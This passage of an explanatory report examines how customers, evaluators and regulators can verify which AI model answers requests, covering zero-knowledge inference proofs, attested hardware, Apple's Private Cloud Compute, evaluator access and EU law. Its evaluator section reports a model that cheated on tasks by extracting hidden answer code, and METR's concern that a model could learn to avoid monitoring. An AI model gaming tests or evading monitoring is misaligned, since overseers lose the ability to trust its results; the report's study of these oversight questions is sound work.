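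| Share of deviation the proof must catch | Checks per answer | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | about 2 times |
| 20% | 981 | about 3 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | about 7 times |

Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of saving money affect most of the computation in an answer. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, substituting a smaller model put 82% of the computation outside the allowance for rounding, and quantizing the weights to 8 or 4 bits put 68% outside it. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a provider that sent one answer in ten to a cheaper model would fail on each of those answers.

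This is reasonable protection against a crude downgrade. But many customers would probably take a valid proof to mean "this model produced this answer", which is a much stronger claim. Song also found that rounding leaves more room for undetected savings on long texts, and wants providers to publish how much room it leaves for each model.

### What Song tested

The largest model with a proof of a whole reply has 4 billion parameters, and that test used only six random checks:

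| Model | Random checks | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,752 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, later version | 153 | 450 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, later version | 6 | 160 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The 450-second proof didn't include any hidden reasoning, because Song's system reached its token limit before the model finished thinking. The slower first version covered 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer. The two versions ran on different chips, so not all of the speed-up comes from the new design.

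Song also reports a verification time of about 10 milliseconds, but only for a small demonstration calculation. The fast verifier can't check a full reply yet, so Song used a slower program for that, which took almost 11 seconds.

The proof took 450 seconds, and preparation brought the total to 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore expects a provider to prove no more than 1% of its answers. Recording the intermediate values also slows down the service. The first version cut its speed by more than half, and a later one cut it by 1% to 13% in tests on Qwen3-4B.

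In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest or faulty ones. These included proofs from a quantized model, a shortened conversation and an altered system prompt. Song designed these cases, and attacks by other people would test the verifier better.

### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Both FlashProve and FlashProve-Next come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The Anthropic team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean because its model Claude helped build FlashProve, and people can find Claude's choices hard to check.

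For FlashProve-Next, Lean checked the calculation of how many random samples are needed and the argument that a dishonest provider's chances are limited over many attempts. It also checked that the rule for choosing tokens never rejects an honest choice, as long as rounding stays within its limits.

Lean didn't check that the program that builds the equations is correct, and the proof assumes that one of the main cryptographic components is secure. Song tested the rounding rules on real models but didn't prove them in Lean. The newer, faster version still lacks a complete proof that it reveals nothing secret.

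The design also includes more than the software does in other areas. When a check fails, the design also counts later steps that depended on the faulty one, up to three levels away, but the full test, with 315 checks, covered only one level. The newer version needs about 100 gigabytes of memory to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song lists as future work proofs for models with 30 billion parameters or more, support for other kinds of chips, and a way to hide which type of model a provider is running.

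### A commitment to which weights?

Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. If a provider committed to a small model and published its fingerprint under the name of a large one, every proof would still be valid, so someone has to check that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model.

Checking the fingerprint is easier when the weights are public, because an outsider can compute it from them and compare. FlashProve-Next mixes secret random numbers into the fingerprint so that nobody can use it to test guesses about the weights. The provider would have to reveal those numbers for the comparison to work.

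If the provider of a closed model sent a proof with each answer during an evaluation, the evaluator could publish the fingerprint with the results. Customers could then check that later answers came from the same weights. Constantin lists this among the uses that Anthropic has in mind. The fingerprint would match the model only until the next update, when the provider would have to commit to new weights.

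A July 2026 paper, *Hollow-LLM Attack*, shows that a proof tied to committed weights doesn't guarantee that the provider did as much computing as the model's advertised size implies. Proofs also can't show that a model is safe. If the committed weights contain a hidden fault, the provider can still give a valid proof that it ran the faulty model.

### Who offers proofs

A few specialist companies offer proofs of inference commercially. Lagrange Labs released the code of its system, DeepProve, in June 2026. In its press release, the company calls the system production-grade and says it has generated more than 12 million proofs. The working examples are classifiers and small models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 3, so the number of proofs is little evidence of how the system would cope with a large reasoning model. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with results from an early version,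 according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

Anthropic is the only large provider developing these systems. It has published FlashProve's code for anyone to use, but describes the project as "intermediate progress", and the published results are for Meta's model, not Claude. It is unclear whether any large provider supplies proofs to its customers, even privately. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't add proofs on their own.

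## Relying on attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation because the provider has to prove the model's calculation itself. Showing which program did the calculation takes much less. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine, and the processor can sign an attestation of what is running inside. In recent tests, running a model this way reduced its speed by between 1% and 39%, depending mostly on the software. The customer still has to trust the hardware and anyone with physical access to it.

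### How remote attestation works

Not even the machine's operating system can read or change a program inside a TEE. But isolation alone doesn't tell a customer on the other side of the internet which program is in there, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out in a proposal for protecting the routers that relay requests to AI models. Remote attestation supplies the missing evidence:

1. The processor loads the program and computes a hash of the exact image it loaded. This hash is the measurement, and any change to the program changes it.
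2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
3. The customer sends a nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the program's public key.
5. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is the right one, and that the measurement matches a published value for the expected software.
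6. The customer uses the program's public key to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

The signature in step 5 traces back to the manufacturer because the manufacturer has certified the chip's signing key. The encrypted channel is essential because, without it, a genuine report could come from a different machine than the one that answers. In practice, the customer's software would do all of this automatically.

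### Adding the GPU

Most of a large model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), but the program that controls the GPUs runs on an ordinary processor. Cai and colleagues explain that a protected GPU therefore has to be paired with a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system inside a TEE. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has offered the GPU protection, which it calls Confidential Computing, since its Hopper generation of chips.

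In confidential computing mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor, and a machine with several GPUs also encrypts the traffic between them. The customer's software checks two signed reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed.

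The measurement that the processor takes at start-up covers only the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its settings. It doesn't cover the disk, where the model and the software that serves it are stored. Cai and colleagues built a prototype endpoint that extends the protection one step at a time:

```
processor          measures  →  operating system core and start-up program
start-up program   checks    →  disk, including the inference server
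inference server   checks    →  model weights
```

The inference server would detect a change to the weights. If someone swapped in an inference server that skipped this check, the start-up program would detect the swap, and replacing the start-up program would change the measurement. The prototype's public page listed its measurement, a hash of its public key, and links to the files anyone would need to recompute the measurement.

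### The argument for hardware over statistics

Cai and colleagues turned to hardware after finding that tests of a model's text couldn't reliably detect quantization or occasional substitution. In a later version of their paper, they added that ordinary numerical variation in production systems makes methods based on log-probabilities unreliable. Attestation avoids this problem because it doesn't compare outputs. The measurement is the same however busy the server is, and the customer doesn't need a reference model or hundreds of test requests.

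Part of this argument is now weaker because Token-DiFR can detect quantization despite the numerical variation. But Token-DiFR needs a trusted copy of the model, so the argument for hardware still holds for closed models.

This method requires the provider to take part, and Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier. They say that customers using it trust the integrity of the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty. Their later claim that TEEs give "provable" guarantees is true only if the hardware works as intended.

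### What confidential mode costs

To measure the slowdown, Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a single H100 chip with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it reduced throughput only from 971 to 943. They argue that the second result matters more to providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64, or only 6 and 11 milliseconds.

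A newer test on the same type of chip found a larger loss. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a confidential machine from Google Cloud and sent it requests at a steady rate. Throughput fell by 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one, so a provider would need roughly 18% and 21% more chips, respectively, to generate the same number of tokens. The first token took 22% longer to arrive with the small model and 28% longer with the larger one. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode.

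Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer B200 chips in June 2026, changing only the confidential mode between runs:

| Test | Chips | Model and conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B, 1 request at a time | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
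| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 35% to 39% |

The difference between 1.5% and 39% comes mainly from how the software sends commands to the GPU. The model's arithmetic runs at almost the same speed in confidential mode, but every command crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated model that sent about 181 separate commands for each step of generation, a step took 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.6 milliseconds without it. When the software bundled all the commands into one, the times were 2.59 and 2.50 milliseconds.

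Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is the other main source of slowdown, which is why MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost less speed on four chips than on eight. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes another system for running models in TEEs, reports that the overhead on H200 chips is high for small batches and short inputs and shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a low overhead, and they didn't measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machine. But they controlled their comparison carefully, and they reported a 39% result that is unfavorable to the technology. A provider with good engineers could probably keep the loss of throughput close to 3%. If Anthropic lost 3% of its throughput and passed the whole cost on to customers, Fable 5.2's output price would rise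 from $40 to about $41.24 per million tokens. FlashProve's proofs, by comparison, take at least 71 times as much chip time as processing the same text once.

### What the measured software has to do

Attestation certifies which software a machine has installed but doesn't guarantee what the machine computes afterwards, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes. An attestation that covers only an operating system and a general-purpose inference server therefore leaves open which model is answering. For each claim a provider makes, the measured software has to collect the evidence itself and include it in something the hardware or a protected key signs:

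| Claim | What the measured software has to do |
|---|---|
| The named model answered | Hash the weights it loads and report the hash |
| It ran at the stated precision | Hash the quantized file, and report any setting that changes precision while the model runs |
| The hidden prompt was the usual one | Hash the prompt and link it to the answer |
| The request used this many tokens | Count the tokens, and sign the count together with hashes of the request and answer |

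*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how attestation works for a closed model behind an open-source server. The weights stay secret, but the server computes their hash and adds it to the attestation. The customer can trust the hash because the server's code is public and the measurement shows that this code is running.

As with the fingerprint in a zero-knowledge proof, the customer still has to know which model the hash belongs to. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest tying the model's name to one hash and checking that the hash never changes. This would reveal any later change to the weights, including changes too small for the monitoring methods described earlier to detect, but it wouldn't show that the weights were the right ones to begin with. *Attestable Audit* proposes running a benchmark on the same weights inside another TEE, which would link the hash to a benchmark result.

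*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further with software that signs a record for each answer. The record links the customer's input, the system prompt and the output to a hash of the weights, which the software computes once at start-up. A customer who kept these records could later show which weights produced a disputed answer.

Verifying numerical precision takes more care. A developer may sign its original 16-bit weights, but Liu and Tsai point out that this signature doesn't establish which quantized version a user should accept. Hashing the quantized file identifies the exact file that the server loaded, but doesn't show that it is a faithful conversion of the original, because someone who tampered with the weights during quantization could sign the result just as easily. Some reductions in precision aren't recorded in the file at all, such as compressing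 the cache to 8 bits, which is a setting the server applies while running.

Attestation could help customers most with verifying token counts, because software inside a TEE can count hidden reasoning tokens without revealing even the sample that CoIn requires. The counting would have to happen inside the TEE, since a billing system elsewhere could report false numbers, and the customer would have to compare the signed counts with the invoice. The record would also need to include the hidden prompt, in case it caused the model to generate unnecessary tokens.

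### Why someone has to read the code

A measurement is a long number. If the code behind it is secret, a customer can tell that the provider is running the same program as yesterday but not what the program does. A program that switched to a cheaper model at busy times would have the same measurement all day.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* states that a measurement identifies good code only if it can be traced to source code that someone has audited and that builds reproducibly. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, and therefore the same measurement. Reproducible builds are achievable for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, could be rebuilt identically.

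This may be harder for large AI providers, because their serving software includes custom code that they change often and don't want competitors to see. An auditor could inspect the code in confidence and publish the approved measurement, but every update would produce a new measurement and need another inspection. Cai and colleagues want the inference program to be open source, with only the weights kept private. A provider could reduce the burden by keeping the part that hashes weights and counts tokens small and separate, so that most updates didn't change it.

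Users could have received an accurate attestation of Claude Fable 5's weights and still not learned about the hidden limit on the model's answers about AI development. To find the limit, someone would have had to inspect the part of the system that applied it. Attestation doesn't detect unintentional errors either. A server with the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 would have produced a valid attestation of the faulty software.

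### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented large deployment is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple announced in 2024. It handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple originally built it on its own chips, with an operating system based on the iPhone's.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) describes a system built around a public log of software. Apple records the measurement of all the code that runs on PCC servers in this log, which it can add to but can't rewrite without detection. Before sending a request, a user's device gets a list of available servers and checks each one's certificate and attested measurement. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can decrypt it. The device does this automatically, without any action from the user.

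Apple could still release bad software or give one user a special version, but either would leave a public trace in the log. But Apple promises only to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a device may trust a release for weeks before any researcher can examine it, although the threat of later discovery is still a strong deterrent.

Other parts of the design limit what an insider could do. PCC servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete a user's data after answering. Requests reach Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. The system that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them, so an attacker who controlled one server couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it.

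Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools outsiders can use to inspect the system. Anyone with a recent Mac can download the logged releases, check that the log is consistent and run the server software in a virtual machine. Apple has published the source code of some components, including the software that creates and checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on Private Cloud Compute, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack.

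Most of the code for Apple's system is available only in compiled form, which is much harder to read than source code. When Apple announced the system, the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning software Apple would release for inspection, according to *PCC* (2024) by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's researchers had already shown that an attacker could alter a model as software loaded it. Apple says its tamper protection covers model files as well as code, but the research tools run demonstration models.

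Inspection also doesn't catch every bug before release. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records a flaw in PCC's server software that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker with privileged access to the network. Until Apple fixed it, devices would presumably have trusted the faulty releases, because the software on the servers matched the log.

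### Moving PCC into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to machines it doesn't own. Apple's new models build on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the most demanding requests now go to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip among the components. NVIDIA confirms the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

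Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, with the same protection against rewriting as the software log. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two sources of trust from independent companies, so a flaw in one company's chip shouldn't defeat it. Apple and Google also developed an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple said at the time that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

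This is good evidence that attested inference can work at large scale, with big models and several companies' hardware. It also removes the common objection that only a company that makes its own chips could build such a system.

### Promises about privacy and promises about the model

The five core requirements of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) cover protecting personal data and letting researchers verify that protection. They don't guarantee that a particular model answered or that it ran at a particular precision. PCC does have much of what a check of model identity would need, since each request specifies a model and the tamper protection extends to the model files. But Apple's customers have no published hash for a named model to check an answer against.

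Apple commissions outside audits of how it sets up its Private Cloud Compute servers and protects the information on them, and publishes a new report every quarter. The auditors state that they give no assurance about the AI services themselves.

Google and NVIDIA sell confidential computing mainly as protection for data. A company that rents a confidential machine from Google Cloud gets evidence that Google can't read or alter what runs there. If that company then sells access to a model, its customers aren't protected from the company itself unless it publishes its code and passes the attestation on to them. A company that hosts models with public weights could do this today on rented hardware, much as Cai and colleagues did in their prototype.

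The companies' accounts of PCC on Google Cloud don't describe any way for a developer who buys Gemini through Google's ordinary API to check an attestation. It is unclear whether any other provider of a frontier model offers this to API customers. When a provider advertises "confidential" inference, a customer who wants to verify which model is running needs to know whether the attestation includes a hash of the weights, who has inspected the measured code, and whether the customer's own software can check the result. A provider could offer excellent privacy without giving customers any of this evidence about the model.

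### What the customer still has to trust

An attestation is reliable only if the chip that signs it is secure. The chip's manufacturer designs the isolation, writes much of the firmware (the chip's built-in low-level software) and certifies the signing keys. A mistake in any of these, or a stolen key, could let someone produce a convincing report for software that isn't running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence also depends on up-to-date reference values. A customer with outdated values might accept firmware that the manufacturer has since found to be faulty.

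A customer's software also has to check how the machine is configured, because a machine can be in confidential mode and still lack some of the protections the customer expects. For example, Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their benchmark with Secure Boot, a feature that blocks unauthorised start-up software, turned off. They say that they were measuring speed and make no claim that the set-up was fully secure.

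Physical custody of the hardware is the most awkward problem for inference verification. TEEs were developed largely to protect a customer's data from a cloud company's staff and software. Published physical attacks have undermined attestation on some hardware, and Intel and AMD have responded that these products are not designed to withstand such attacks. That position is reasonable if the machine's owner is honest and controls who can enter the building, but it is less reassuring when the owner is the provider whose claims the customer wants to check.

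Apple does plan for attackers with physical access to PCC. It takes high-resolution images of the components of its own servers, then seals the servers and fits a switch that detects tampering. It inspects them again when they reach the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone when PCC runs on Google's machines. These measures make a large-scale hardware attack expensive and likely to be discovered, but customers can't check them remotely and have to rely on Apple and its auditors.

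The arrangement with Google suggests a partial solution for checking model identity. If a provider runs its model on machines that another company owns and guards, it can't tamper with the hardware without that company's help. The customer would then have to trust two companies not to collude, which is easier to accept than trusting one company not to tamper with evidence about itself.

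## What outside evaluators and regulators can establish

A safety evaluation describes the system the evaluator tested, which may differ from the one the public uses. After the test, the provider may train the model further, change its safeguards or system prompt, or give it a different reasoning budget. Evaluators and regulators can often see things customers cannot, including early versions of a model and its hidden reasoning, but they still need a way to show that their findings apply to the system the public uses.

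A provider can change a model considerably without changing its name, as with Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the methods Anthropic planned for its hidden limit on AI development work, which included rewriting the prompt, altering the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, and adding a small set of extra weights. An evaluator who tested the model without the limit would have measured a more capable assistant than the affected users got.

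### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. It also entered a version of Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The entry did very well, but it was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for conversation, rather than the model people could download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and revised its policies. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according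 to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta didn't tell readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

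Because Maverick's weights were public, LMArena could test the released model itself and correct the record. If Meta had sold Maverick only through its own endpoint, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta to say which version the endpoint was running.

### Linking a finding to a system

A security report on ordinary software lists the affected versions, and a hash identifies each file exactly. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that findings about hosted AI systems have no equivalent, because a model's name refers to a configuration that the provider assembles when a request arrives, including the weights, system prompts, filters, settings, software and chips.

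They call a name stable if it leads to the same configuration on every occasion that a finding is meant to cover:

r(i, c) = s for every c in C

Here i is the name, c is one occasion (a particular time, user or region), s is the configuration, and C is the full set of occasions. If the same name leads to materially different configurations on different occasions in C, Ristea and Mavroudis call the finding "unbound". The finding may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether it applies to a later system.

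Ristea and Mavroudis give two examples of outsiders being unable to tell which version of a model they were dealing with. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still held. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the US responded, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

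OpenAI has offered some help with this. Some of its responses include a field called system_fingerprint, a code for the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account:

| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
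| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the most stable name, two random requests would have had the same fingerprint less than a fifth of the time, so an evaluator who recorded the fingerprint during a test would usually see a different one afterwards.

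This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights behind its dated names. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the field covers, and a different chip or software version might change its value. Chauvin and colleagues found no large changes at OpenAI's endpoints in the second half of 2025, so many of the fingerprints probably come from the same weights running on different servers. An evaluator can't tell from the field whether a change is harmless or important. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface for developers.

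Ristea and Mavroudis say that an auditor without a stable reference has to either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later conversation as possibly involving an unaudited system. They see attestation and regular tests of the endpoint's behaviour as two possible remedies.

### Which version evaluators test

Most outside evaluators have the same access as any customer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that only a few evaluators got early or privileged access. Companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators another chance to test them. The documents companies published with new models sometimes didn't name the evaluators or explain their methods.

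Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. Brundage and colleagues mention collaborations in which the institutes tested models with access to the reasoning or to internal documents. They also report that the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The fixes were a good outcome, but they meant that the released models differed from the ones the institutes had tested, so someone needed to check the fixes.

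In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. It listed the British and American institutes and three private organisations among its testers, but didn't say which tested which version. A launch candidate is much closer to what customers get than an early checkpoint is, although the company can still change the system prompt or safeguards around it.

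One of those private organisations was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help. Its account of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually specific (METR, 2026). METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning, which customers can't see.

Evaluators can learn from testing a model both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed, while tests with safeguards are closer to what the public can do. But METR's post doesn't describe any check that the final checkpoint METR received was the model OpenAI later served.

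Even when an evaluator tests the right version of a model, the result can depend heavily on scoring. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person, and estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so someone repeating the test would need the same instructions as well as the same weights.

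### What evaluators take on trust

Evaluators need some information that only the company can provide. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" for the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, but the answers were still self-reported. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a similar questionnaire and told it about internal incidents.

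METR thinks outside testing before release can't answer some of the most important questions. A future model that showed fewer signs of bad behaviour might have improved, or it might have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR says telling these apart requires deep access to internal systems.

Evaluators may also depend on the company for permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

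Company documents can change between review and publication too. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. METR expected the public version to have the same content as the revised one, and promised a new review if any changes affected its opinion. It also published a list of the differences between its two reviews, so readers can see which version each opinion is about.

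METR negotiated better terms for a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report. But any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether others took part and left. METR also let companies remove confidential details and left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant. It says its need for good working relationships influenced some of these decisions.

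METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 without the company's involvement. Both models have public weights, so an evaluator can keep a copy and repeat the test later, which isn't possible with a closed model unless the company agrees.

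### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Like METR, the other three study how AI models behave or work internally.

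Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms on which OpenAI gives access to outside evaluators. Depending on the assessment, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

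Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

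In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the pilot falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme and considers the evaluators credible. The terms still improve on testing a model through an API, because the evaluators can examine how OpenAI trained the model and what the model did inside the company.

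The pilot has a more basic limitation for customers. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the evaluators may learn a great deal about a checkpoint without anyone establishing that the public service runs it.

### What European regulators can demand

A regulator can examine a model without the provider's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can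 fine a provider that refuses.

In principle, this access is enough for several checks that customers can't do, such as inspecting the software that counts tokens. But the Commission can use the power only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate those serious risks. The Act requires providers to document their models and, for the models that pose the greatest risks, to test them and keep them secure. It has no specific rule on counting tokens correctly or delivering the model a customer paid for.

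Artola Velasco and colleagues cite another part of the Act, Article 74(13), as evidence that regulators could force providers to open their systems to an auditor. The article gives national authorities access to an AI system's source code only if the Act classes the system as high-risk and other ways of checking it have proved insufficient. An ordinary dispute about an API bill wouldn't meet these conditions.

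The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for the most serious risks. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. After release, they should give some evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning where available, and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

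The Code also requires a company to update its risk report to the Commission if a change to a model seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for answering requests, so a larger reasoning budget could count. But switching customers to a cheaper, weaker model would usually reduce these risks, so it wouldn't trigger an update even if customers were getting much worse answers.

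### Disclosure and consumer law

American disclosure laws have a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that such laws assume people can tell one version of a system from the next, though in practice usually only the developer can.

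Consumer law addresses the customer's problem more directly. A 2019 EU directive requires a digital service to match its contract in description, quantity and quality. If a problem appears while a consumer is receiving a continuous service, the trader generally has to prove that the service met the contract. The directive also restricts how traders can change a service, and consumers can usually cancel if a change makes it noticeably worse. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, including false claims about what a company sells.

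A provider that charged for one model and secretly supplied another would face a strong case under either law. But the European directive protects individuals buying for private purposes, while many API customers are businesses that have to rely mainly on their contracts. Most customers would also struggle to find enough evidence to bring a complaint. A regulator might decide to investigate because of a failed statistical test, and could then demand records that the customer can't see.

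### What the standards leave out

Zhou and colleagues compared their list of security goals with seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, China's rules on generative AI, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST. None of the seven requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens they should pay for.

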